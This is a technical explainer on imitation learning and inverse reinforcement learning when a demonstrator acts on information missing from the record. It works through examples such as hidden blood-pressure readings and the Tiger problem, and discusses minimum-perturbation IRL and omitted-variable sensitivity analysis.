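# Inferring rewards from demonstrations when the demonstrator knows things the learner cannot see

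## What the learner sees and what the demonstrator saw

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of someone else acting. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from such records what the actor was trying to achieve. Engineers use both when nobody can write down the goal. For example, hardly anyone could specify good driving as a formula, but many people can drive while a camera records them. The person or system in the record is the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"), and the system that learns from the record is the learner.

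In their standard form, both methods assume that the record contains all the information the demonstrator acted on. But people often act on things they have heard, remembered or guessed that were never recorded. A learner that ignores this can copy the visible behaviour perfectly and still do badly, or it can infer goals the demonstrator never had. More data of the same kind will not help, because it will lack the same kind of information.

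A driver may hear a car horn while the camera filming the drive has no microphone. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) present a toy model of this case in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Three variables describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 with equal odds. The horn sounds when an odd number of them are 1, the driver reacts to the horn, and the reward is 1 if the reaction fits the traffic and 0 if it doesn't. The driver always scores 1. A learner with cameras on every side can also score 1, because it can work out from the traffic whether the horn sounded. Without the side camera, every policy open to the learner scores 0.5 on average. The odd-or-even rule is deliberately harsh, since two of the variables give no information about the third. On a real road, the remaining cameras would probably show something useful and the loss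 would be smaller.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, and the actor takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function r is the numerical measure of success that the demonstrator is assumed to pursue, and the value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, often with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. In the driving case, the driver's state includes the horn but the recorded state does not, so the driver's policy depends on a variable missing from the learner's data.

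Behaviour cloning fits a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over the record. It needs no access to the environment. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove that cloning reaches the demonstrator's expected reward whenever the learner sees every direct cause of the action and no unrecorded factor links the action to anything else. When that condition fails, cloning may still work, as it does for the car with all its cameras, and a graphical test can identify the cases where it does.

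IRL searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Modern versions pose this as a minimax problem. In the form that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, it reads, in words:

minimise over r, maximise over π: (value of π under r) − (value of the demonstrator under r) + β × (entropy of π)

The inner problem takes a guessed reward and finds the policy that beats the demonstrator by the widest margin under it. The outer problem revises the guess to shrink that margin, ending at the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour can be improved on least. The entropy term, with weight β, favours policies that keep some randomness and ensures that each reward has exactly one best policy.

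The same problem has a second reading, in terms of how often a policy visits each situation. The occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

the discounted frequency of each state-action pair, and the policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that if the learner may guess any reward at all, the policy that comes out has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The intuition is simple enough: if the two measures differed at some pair, a reward placed on that pair would expose the difference. Ho and Ermon also cite an older result that only one policy fits any given occupancy measure. So with unlimited data, a fully recorded state and no limits on the reward, IRL and cloning should end up at the same policy, at least in the states the demonstrator visits.

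### Seeing an action and setting it

Cloning and IRL both start from how often things occur together in the recorded demonstrations. The learner's performance depends on what happens when it acts, which can be quite different from what those patterns suggest. Causal inference provides the terms for describing this difference.

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and from background factors that follow some probability distribution. A causal diagram shows the model's structure without the functions or the distribution. It has a node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a two-headed arrow between any two variables that share a background factor. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and its consequences. The intervention do(a) fixes the action at the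 constant a, overriding the function that normally determines it, and leaves every other function unchanged. In the diagram, this deletes the arrows into the action.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing an action and taking it. Finding that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and so about rain and how slippery the pavement is, but switching it on for ten minutes yourself gives you no evidence about the season.

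With an action a, an outcome y and a hidden confounder u, the two quantities are

P(y | a) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σᵤ P(y | a, u) P(u)

and they differ only in the last factor. When someone else chose the action, the choice carries information about u, so the average runs over the cases in which that person would have chosen a. When the learner sets the action, the average runs over everybody.

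When the demonstrator sees something the learner cannot, the learner can rank treatments in the wrong order. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the example of a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Privacy rules keep age out of the record. In the version here, age is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and a patient recovers on treatment 0 if younger than 0.4 and on treatment 1 if younger than 0.3 (the original leaves the difference between these cutoffs as a parameter). In the record, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because every patient who got it was older than 0.8, while 37.5% recover on treatment 1. Yet if everyone got treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with only 30% if everyone got treatment 1. A learner that chooses by recorded recovery rates therefore picks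 the worse treatment, however many records it has.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give a driving example that applies directly to imitation. The driver accelerates exactly when the tail light of the car in front is off, but the light is not visible in the drone footage filmed from above. The outcome is good (y = 1) when the action suits the light. In the recorded data, P(y = 1 | a) is 1 for both actions because the driver always chooses correctly. If the action is instead set without regard to the light, P(y = 1 | do(a)) is 0.5 for both. A clone that accelerates at random half the time matches the driver's recorded action frequencies exactly but receives half the reward.

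### What is hidden, and from whom

Whether a variable is hidden depends on the observer. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a demonstrator that moves by setting its joint torques can sense the orientation of its own torso and uses it as an input. For an imitator without that sensor, the orientation is another hidden confounder. The horn and the tail light are also private information, meaning information that the demonstrator used and the learner lacks.

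Other hidden variables escape the demonstrator too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, illustrate both with airline pricing. Staff who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset omits, which makes these private information. Operating costs also move the final price, but the staff don't know them when they set the margin, and the dataset omits them as well. For the learner these costs are noise, hidden from both parties. In symbols, the recorded action is

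aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ,

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, uᵒ the private information and uᵋ the noise.

A learner should reproduce the effect of the season on prices, as far as it can, and remove the effect of the costs. Past states and actions carry information about both. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, 2022) studies demonstrators with private information that a learner can gradually infer from the history of an episode. But when noise persists from one step to the next, that history is also correlated with the noise. Shao and colleagues show that a clone that conditions on history then learns the average intended action plus a nonzero average noise, both conditional on that history. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) removes such noise with instruments, which are variables that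 shift what the demonstrator observes but are unrelated to the noise.

A demonstrator may also have only partial information about something that affects the outcome. Suppose that in the horn case, the horn is wrong one time in ten. The driver still follows it and now scores 0.9. A learner with all the cameras has more information about the traffic than the driver does, so the record contains everything it needs to drive well. But if it wrongly assumes that the driver also saw all the traffic, it may explain the driver's bad reactions by inferring that the driver sometimes wanted the wrong outcome. Cloning avoids this mistake because it doesn't infer what the driver wanted, but it copies the driver's errors at the rate they occurred.

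Causal confusion is a different problem from hidden variables, although papers on imitation often discuss them together. In causal confusion, the learner can see the true cause of the demonstrator's action but relies on something correlated with it instead. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same video. One sees the whole picture, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other sees the picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the brake light is on. Since the light comes on only after braking, this network fails to brake when it should, even with the pedestrian or traffic light in full view.

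The useful quantity is the probability that the driver would brake if someone turned the light on by hand. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) writes this as P(brake | do(light on)). It equals the ordinary frequency of braking, which is far lower than the near-certainty of braking when the light is on in the recorded data.

There is fairly good evidence that this happens outside thought experiments. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in several standard control tasks, including the video game Pong. The extra input lowered prediction error on held-out Pong demonstrations but also lowered the score in play. They also point to earlier driving results in the game GTA V, where a policy that could use the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that couldn't. But it drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's distance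 measure) and had nearly twice the collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Their remedy is to train a single network on many subsets of the inputs, then choose among the subsets by querying the demonstrator or by running the policies and comparing rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked to steer the network towards the true cause. Both approaches assume that the learner sees enough to form a good policy. Shao and colleagues similarly observe that work on causal confusion implicitly assumes an environment without latent variables. This assumption fails for the car with no side camera and no microphone, because no subset of its inputs would be enough.

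### Three aims

How much a hidden variable harms learning depends on the learner's goal, which might be to recover the demonstrator's reward function, to find a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, or to predict how well a new policy would perform. Each goal requires identifying a different quantity. A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

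Recovering the reward is the most demanding goal in one respect, because a policy can match the demonstrator's behaviour without establishing why the demonstrator acted that way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the two separately, using a distance between distributions for behaviour and an error in the parameters for the reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) shows that even a perfect match of occupancy measures need not yield action values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. If the action values don't satisfy this equation, the reward cannot be worked out from them.

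Rewards are ambiguous even when nothing is hidden. For example, adding the same constant to every reward in a task of fixed length leaves the best policy unchanged. Recording the horn would remove the error caused by omitting it, but this ambiguity would remain.

A learner can match the demonstrator's performance while failing at the other two aims. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver accelerates nine times in ten for reasons unrelated to the road, the distance to the car in front depends only on that choice, and the reward is α times the distance, with α unknown. A clone earns 0.9α, the same as the driver, whatever α is. Always accelerating would earn α, but the learner can't determine even the sign of α from the recorded actions and distances. If the learner knows from elsewhere that α is positive, IRL does better than cloning by selecting constant acceleration,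 which earns α. That gain depends on correctly predicting what a new policy would do. In the tail-light case, the same calculation with P(y | a) in place of P(y | do(a)) gives every policy a perfect score, and the policy it selects earns half of what the driver does.

The reverse can happen too. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a hidden variable sets the demonstrator's action, the action sets an intermediate variable, and the outcome is good when the intermediate variable matches the hidden one. The demonstrator always succeeds, but the learner succeeds half the time, whatever it does. Yet in a diagram of this shape, records of the intermediate variable and the outcome are enough in principle to compute the value of any policy the learner could adopt. The learner could therefore calculate its exact shortfall in advance but could not reduce it.

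## How private information leads to a wrong reward

Suppose treatment A works for the 25% of a hospital's patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B works for the rest, who have high blood pressure. The doctors measure each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the learner's dataset lists only the treatments. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) uses this case to show how a missing measurement can make expert doctors look careless. The paper puts no values on the treatments, so the figures below are illustrative.

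To the learner, all the patients look the same. Many IRL methods assume a logit model of choice, in which the demonstrator usually picks the better action but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake:

P(B) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Since 75% of patients got B, the best-fitting reward based on the record has r_B − r_A = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The learner infers that B is the better treatment and that the doctors made a mistake with every patient who got A. Benac and colleagues point out that a policy based only on the record has to treat identical-looking patients identically, so it can't match doctors who treated them differently.

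### Why the frequencies carry no trace of the stakes

The table gives the average reward per patient for four policies, counting a wrong treatment as 0. In the middle column, every correct treatment is worth 1. In the last column, A is worth 10 to a patient with low pressure, perhaps because it saves the patient's life, and B is still worth 1 to a patient with high pressure.

| Policy | Every correct choice worth 1 | A worth 10 to low-pressure patients |
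|---|---|---|
| The doctors, who see the pressure | 1 | 3.25 |
| Always A | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Always B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Copy the frequencies (A 25%, B 75%) | 0.625 | 1.19 |

With equal stakes, the inferred reward is wrong about the doctors' preferences but still useful. A learner that maximizes it gives everyone B, which is the best policy available without seeing blood pressure and better than copying how often the doctors chose each option. Such a reward can be good enough for imitation, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes, but not for understanding someone's preferences.

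When A is worth 10, the inferred reward fails at both. The doctors behave as before, so the learner again infers an advantage of 1.10 for B and recommends B for everyone. But always giving A would now earn more than three times as much. Even copying the frequencies would do better than following the inferred reward.

The doctors compare the treatments for one patient at a time. When a patient has low pressure, they choose A whether it is worth 1 or 10, so the share of patients who get A is the share who have low pressure. A learner that can't see the pressure must instead know whether 0.25 × (value of A when A is right) exceeds 0.75 × (value of B when B is right), which happens when A is worth more than three times as much as B. The record contains no information about the ratio of these values. If the same doctors moved to a hospital where 60% of patients had low pressure, the inferred advantage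 of B would change from 1.10 to −0.41, although nobody's goals had changed.

More records of the same kind don't correct the error, because the inferred advantage reflects how common low pressure is. They only make the learner more certain of the wrong number. The 95% confidence interval for the inferred advantage runs from about 0.65 to 1.55 with 100 patients, and from about 1.05 to 1.14 with 10,000.

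If the record included blood pressure, the learner could see that A goes with low pressure and B with high, and would learn the right treatment policy. It still couldn't infer the stakes, because doctors who are always right make the same choices whatever the stakes are. Doctors who were unsure of the pressure would reveal more, because their choices would depend on the stakes. A doctor who thinks the pressure is low with probability p should give A when p × (value of A) exceeds (1 − p) × (value of B). If A and B are worth the same, p must be above 1/2, but if A is worth 10 times as much as B, p only has to be above 1/11. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) observes that researchers generally apply IRL where the human faces no uncertainty, and in this example those choices are the least informative about the stakes.

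### Common misreadings

The learner infers that B is better on average when A is, so its estimate of the average difference has the wrong sign. It also infers that the doctors are irrational when they are not. Logit models often include a parameter β for how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, and the record determines only the product β(r_B − r_A) = 1.10. The learner could therefore conclude that the doctors strongly prefer B but are careless, or that they are careful but nearly indifferent. Both conclusions are false. If the hospital then overrode the doctors and gave B to everyone, the average reward would fall from 3.25 to 0.75 in the case where A is worth 10.

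Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, warn against treating systematic behaviour as random error. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. The doctors have no bias to correct, but a model that treats their use of A as noise makes a similar mistake.

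A learner may also wrongly infer that the demonstrator likes an action it took only to get information. Tiger, a standard problem, shows how this could happen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) uses it as one of several tests. An agent stands before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. After listening once, the agent is 85% sure which door is safe, but opening it would still be worth only 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After two matching sounds, the agent is about 97% sure and opening the door is worth about 6.7, so a good agent listens at least twice.

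Suppose a learner assumes that the agent always knew where the tiger was. With the tiger in the same place, the agent sometimes listens and sometimes opens the correct door, which makes sense for an informed agent only if both are equally good. The tiger's position is drawn afresh after each opening, so neither choice improves an informed agent's future prospects. The learner would therefore conclude that listening is worth 10, the same as opening the correct door, when its true reward is −1. A smaller error would also do harm. Choi and Kim consider a reward function that values listening at 3.05. The optimal policy for that function earns 1.02 on the true reward, compared with 1.93 for the truly optimal policy. In their Heaven/Hell problem, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which of two places is heaven. A learner that thought the agent already knew could conclude that the agent values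 visiting the priest for its own sake.

The learner can also infer the wrong reward when the record contains something the demonstrator did not know. Suppose the blood pressure reading arrives an hour after the doctor has to decide. If A is worth 10, doctors who know only that a quarter of patients have low pressure should give A to everyone. But if the dataset lists the reading beside the decision, the learner will treat the doctors as having knowingly given A to patients with high pressure, and will infer that A is better for those patients too. The remedy is to remove the reading from the data, or at least to correct its timing. Such timing errors can easily happen when someone regroups a clinical record into fixed time steps, since a decision and a later result may land in the same step. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) studies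 such regrouping in a simulated trial.

### A correct reward with a wrong forecast

Private information can spoil IRL even when the learner has the right reward. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with their tail-light example, in which y is 1 when the action suits a light that the drone footage omits. The reward is αy, and the learner already knows this, including that α is positive. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall:

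minimise over π, maximise over α > 0: α E[y] − α E[y | do(π)]

The driver always gets y = 1, so the first term is α. For the second, the learner needs to forecast what its own policy would achieve. Standard methods take the average outcome recorded for each action and weight it by how often the new policy would take that action:

π(0) E[y | a = 0] + π(1) E[y | a = 1] = π(0) + π(1) = 1

The shortfall is α − α = 0 for every policy. If nothing were hidden from the learner, a shortfall of zero would guarantee that it did as well as the driver.

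Here every policy available to the learner earns 0.5α, so it has not missed a better one. It wrongly expects to earn as much as the driver, and earns half as much. Better inference about the reward would not help, because the learner already knows the reward. In the treatment example, by contrast, the learner chooses a worse policy than it could have because it has the wrong reward.

### Modelling what the demonstrator believed

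Several IRL methods drop the assumption that the demonstrator knows the full state of the world. Choi and Kim use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent never sees the state directly and instead receives observations that depend on it. The agent keeps a belief b(s), which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after taking action a and observing z:

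b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and O gives the probability of each observation. The agent's expected reward from an action a under belief b is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). To learn from recorded behaviour, the algorithm starts with a candidate reward and computes the best policy for an agent with these beliefs. It then adjusts the reward to maximize the margin by which the demonstrator's policy outperforms the computed one, and repeats these steps until the two policies perform about equally well.

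In Tiger, the learner avoids the misreading if the record includes the sounds the agent heard. It can then work out that the agent was unsure when it listened and fairly sure when it opened a door, which fits a small penalty for listening. In one set of experiments, Choi and Kim gave their method the demonstrator's complete policy. In four of five test problems, including Tiger and Heaven/Hell, the recovered reward led to a policy as good as the demonstrator's. In the fifth, where a rover samples rocks, the resulting policy fell short of the demonstrator's by 13.42.

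But the method requires T and O, as well as either the demonstrator's beliefs or the observations needed to reconstruct them. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption about beliefs in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*. Their algorithm handles problems with tens of thousands of states and can use rules about the task, such as staying on the road until the vehicle reaches its target. They present these rules as only a partial remedy for the difference in information.

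Other methods can work with a noisy trace of what the demonstrator knew. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) describes a learner trying to slip past a patrolling robot that is often out of view. The learner can hear the robot moving, and it estimates the robot's position and action using a model of how sound depends on them. In the hospital, a record of heart rates might serve the same purpose if heart rate varied with blood pressure in a way the learner understood. The dataset in the example has no such trace apart from the treatments.

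Demonstrators can also be wrong about how the world works. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people whose actions would be nearly optimal if the world followed the rules they have in mind. For example, someone who underestimates inertia may steer a spacecraft badly even though their goal is sensible. The paper's algorithm takes a person's actions in tasks with known rewards and finds the rules under which those actions make the most sense. It then uses those rules to infer what the person wants in a new task. In a study with 12 people playing the game Lunar Lander, the inferred rules explained the players' actions better than the game's real rules did.

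The method relies heavily on the known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say that it could in principle work without them, but that learning the correct rules then usually becomes too difficult. One task with a known reward isn't enough, because a person who believed that every action led straight to the goal might do anything. They therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person's rules are close to the real ones, in which case the learner must also know the real rules.

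Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. They define a range of possible people, each with a set of preferences, initial beliefs, a level of random error and perhaps a weakness for immediate rewards. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination from observed behaviour. In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe when a shorter one leads past a doughnut shop, and a nearby noodle shop is closed. The person may have been avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The long route is evidence that the person likes noodles if they probably believed the shop was open; otherwise, it gives no information about whether they like noodles.

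### Why a belief model cannot fill in a missing variable

In the noodle example, the modeller knows that the shop exists and is closed, and is unsure only whether the person knew. With private information the situation is reversed, because the demonstrator knew something that the learner doesn't. POMDPs describe a decision-maker's uncertainty well, but the doctors in the hospital aren't uncertain.

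The learner could still add a hidden variable to its model and suppose that the doctors saw it. To find out what this achieves, compare two explanations of the record. In one, B is always better and the doctors slip with 25% of patients at random. In the other, the doctors never slip and 25% of patients have a hidden condition that calls for A. For n_A patients on A and n_B on B, both explanations give the recorded sequence of treatments the same probability:

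0.25^(n_A) × 0.75^(n_B)

By Bayes' rule, the record doesn't change the relative odds of the two explanations, careless doctors and a missing variable, so choosing between them requires something outside the record. Benac and colleagues suggest favoring the carelessness explanation if you trust the data collection, and the missing variable if you trust the doctors' expertise. Their own method, minimum-perturbation IRL, assumes the doctors are experts and estimates how much missing information it would take to make their choices look optimal.

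Repeated decisions about the same patient would be more informative. A patient whose pressure stayed low would get A every time, whereas random mistakes would be scattered across patients and visits. A learner with such a record could infer that the doctors were probably responding to something it couldn't see, but it still couldn't determine whether A was worth 1 or 10.

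## Checking whether the record omits something the demonstrator used

A record may be missing something if the demonstrator acts differently in situations that look the same. In the hospital with two treatments, a quarter of the apparently identical patients get A and the rest get B. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The doctors see something the record omits, such as blood pressure.
- B is right for everyone, and the doctors sometimes slip.
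- The doctors have different goals. For example, a quarter of them might always choose A because it has milder side effects.
- The doctors think the treatments are equally good and happen to pick A a quarter of the time.

We can't tell from the record whether the doctors were careless, used a variable it omits, had different goals, or were indifferent. If patients reach doctors at random, all four explanations give every patient a 25% chance of getting A.

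It helps a little if the record names the doctor who treated each patient. If each doctor uses A about a quarter of the time, different goals are a poor explanation for why only some patients get A. But if one doctor uses A much more than the others, that doctor might have different goals or might work nights, when more patients with low blood pressure arrive.

Information can also be missing without any visible sign. In a record with many continuous measurements, no two situations are exactly alike, so a flexible model can attribute every difference in treatment to some accidental difference in the measurements.

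Many IRL methods fix their explanation for varied behaviour in advance. Benac and colleagues point out that some infer several kinds of demonstrator or several reward functions. Minimum-perturbation IRL instead uses the same underlying reward for everyone and attributes the remaining variation to missing information.

### How minimum-perturbation IRL works

An episode is one run of decisions, such as a patient's stay in hospital. Let xₙₜ be the recorded situation at step t of episode n, and aₙₜ the action. The method gives each episode a latent factor zₙ, a set of numbers that stands in for everything the demonstrator saw and the record omits. The factor stays fixed during the episode, but it can affect many decisions. The method looks for the smallest factors that make the actions look close to optimal:

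minimise over r and z₁, …, z_N: Σₙ ‖zₙ‖

subject to: Σₙ,ₜ ‖aₙₜ − π*ᵣ(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ

Here π*ᵣ is the optimal policy for reward r, and ζ is the total mismatch between actions and policy that the researcher will accept. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL, and the mismatch can't fall below some level ζ₀ unless the factors add information. Factors that list every action in the episode can always bring the mismatch to zero, so the useful question is how much less information would be enough.

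The size of z means nothing until something fixes its scale. Suppose z enters the reward as φz, and the learner also chooses φ. Dividing z by ten and multiplying φ by ten would leave every reward unchanged, yet the missing information would look ten times smaller. Benac and colleagues avoid this by fixing the way z enters:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ exp(−‖x − μₖ‖² / 2σ²) × zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

The base reward r̄ is the same for all episodes. Each kernel k is a bump of width σ centred on a point μₖ in the space of recorded situations. If an episode's coefficient for "left" at some kernel is 2, going left earns an extra 2 at the centre of the bump, about 1.2 at distance σ and almost nothing at 3σ. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so it measures how far the episode's reward has to depart from r̄.

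Training has two phases. In phase 1, every z is zero and the method fits the base reward by ordinary IRL, with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. In phase 2, the method freezes the base reward and fits the coefficients and kernel centres, with a penalty on the size of z. The network that estimates action values can also change in phase 2, but a further penalty keeps its estimates for z = 0 close to those from phase 1. Without that penalty, the network could learn to copy the actions, and z would stay small even if a lot of information were missing.

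In practice the penalty on z replaces the limit ζ, so the measured size depends on the penalty's weight. It also depends on how much randomness the model allows in the policy. Sizes can therefore be compared only within a task and under the same settings. Because the base reward comes from ordinary IRL, the method doesn't correct its error. In the hospital example, the base reward would still favour B for everyone.

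### What the experiments found

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a cancer simulator, and intensive-care records, using ordinary IRL as the baseline. They generated 500 expert episodes for each simulated task.

In the navigation tasks, an agent moves up to the centre of a square and then goes left or right depending on a hidden variable. The learner sees only the agent's position. Two of the tasks add a second left-or-right choice. In one, the same hidden variable determines both choices, and in the other, each choice depends on its own hidden variable.

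In the cancer simulator, an expert decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The expert sees the drug concentration, three tissue measurements and the month, and the researchers hide some of these from the learner.

The intensive-care data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. The clinicians could give fluids, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), both or neither. The record has 14 clinical variables plus time.

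| Task | What the learner sees | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with z | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate choices | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but quiescent tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Month, quiescent and damaged quiescent tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
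| Cancer | Month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Accuracy is the share of the demonstrator's actions that the policy matches. The table's navigation results cover only the regions where the hidden variables matter. In the other regions, ordinary IRL matched at least 99.6% of actions.

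The navigation results are the clearest because the researchers know what they hid. One hidden binary variable gives a size of about 1.1 or 1.2, whether it determines one choice or two, and two hidden variables give 2.7. The method also finds where the information is missing. In the cancer task with only the month visible, ordinary IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method placed large perturbations near those months. In the intensive-care data, adding weakly predictive variables hardly changed the size, while adding all the variables cut it by more than half.

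The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look, because the method fits each episode's coefficients to that episode's own actions. With 30 kernels and four actions, each intensive-care stay has 120 coefficients but, on average, only about 60 decisions. The penalty keeps many of the coefficients near zero, but the 90% accuracy still doesn't measure how well the method predicts actions for new patients.

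The sizes are more informative, although they come from one set of demonstrations per experiment and have no error bars. Benac and colleagues warn that kernels may be hard to fit when the record has many variables, so part of the drop from 13.66 to 5.63 could come from a worse kernel fit.

The method also relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal, because it measures unexplained variation and only that assumption justifies attributing the variation to missing information. Suppose the agent in the one-choice task has no hidden information, doesn't care which side it reaches, and tosses a coin at the centre. The demonstrations would look the same, so the method would still report a size of about 1.2 and sort the episodes into the same two groups. The size also doesn't measure how much is at stake in a decision.

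### The same question in regression

Economists and statisticians have long worried about variables missing from a regression. Suppose a researcher estimates the effect of a treatment on an outcome, controlling for the recorded variables X but not for an unrecorded variable Z. The error in the estimate is

bias = γ × δ

where γ is the change in the outcome that goes with one more unit of Z, for people with the same treatment and the same X, and δ is the difference in Z that goes with one more unit of treatment. The data can't reveal this product. As *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes, they can't even refute the claim that the bias is zero. Researchers therefore calculate how strong Z would have to be to overturn the result, and then judge whether such a variable is likely to exist.

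Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, propose a robustness value for this purpose. It is the share of the remaining variation that Z would have to explain, in both the treatment and the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a study in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages expressed more support for peace. With t = 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, f is about 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. For comparison, they use gender, which they argue was probably the strongest influence on who was attacked within a village. A missing variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of the variation in injury. Both are below 13.9%, so it couldn't remove the effect.

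Comparing missing variables with recorded ones is an older idea. In *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) studied whether Catholic high schools raise graduation rates or just attract students who would have graduated anyway. Selection on unrecorded characteristics would have to be 3.55 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to account for the whole effect on graduation, and 1.43 times as strong for college attendance. The comparison assumes, roughly, that the recorded characteristics are a random sample of all those that matter.

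Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows that an estimate can stay stable when controls are added simply because the controls explain little of the outcome. To test a correction, Oster built a dataset on education and wages with a known true effect and left out some of the controls. The corrected bounds contained the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for ordinary confidence intervals.

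Comparing a hidden variable with a recorded one can give the wrong answer. Cinelli and Hazlett simulate a treatment with no effect and a hidden variable exactly as strong as a recorded one. The regression estimates an effect of 0.5. An informal comparison with the recorded variable suggests that adjusting for the hidden one would reduce the estimate to 0.31, when it would actually reduce it to zero. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) finds a similar problem with Oster's measure of robustness. Even when the measure is large, a much smaller amount of selection can reverse the sign of the estimate.

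Benac and colleagues describe minimum-perturbation IRL as similar in spirit, but a large z is a warning, whereas a large robustness value is reassuring. A robustness value is also tied to a particular conclusion, while no value of z marks the point at which giving everyone B becomes a mistake.

Hiding recorded variables gives a rough yardstick for what remains unexplained. In the intensive-care data, hiding all 14 clinical variables added about 8 to the size of z, and 5.6 remained even with the full record. If the kernels worked equally well in both cases, the unexplained variation was about 70% as large as the variation those variables explained.

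### Evidence from outside the record of behaviour

Outcomes can help separate hidden information from random choice. If doctors know something useful that the record omits, their decisions should help predict what happens to patients whose records are identical. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a test and applies it to data on 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. It treats a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that they will need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after being sent home.

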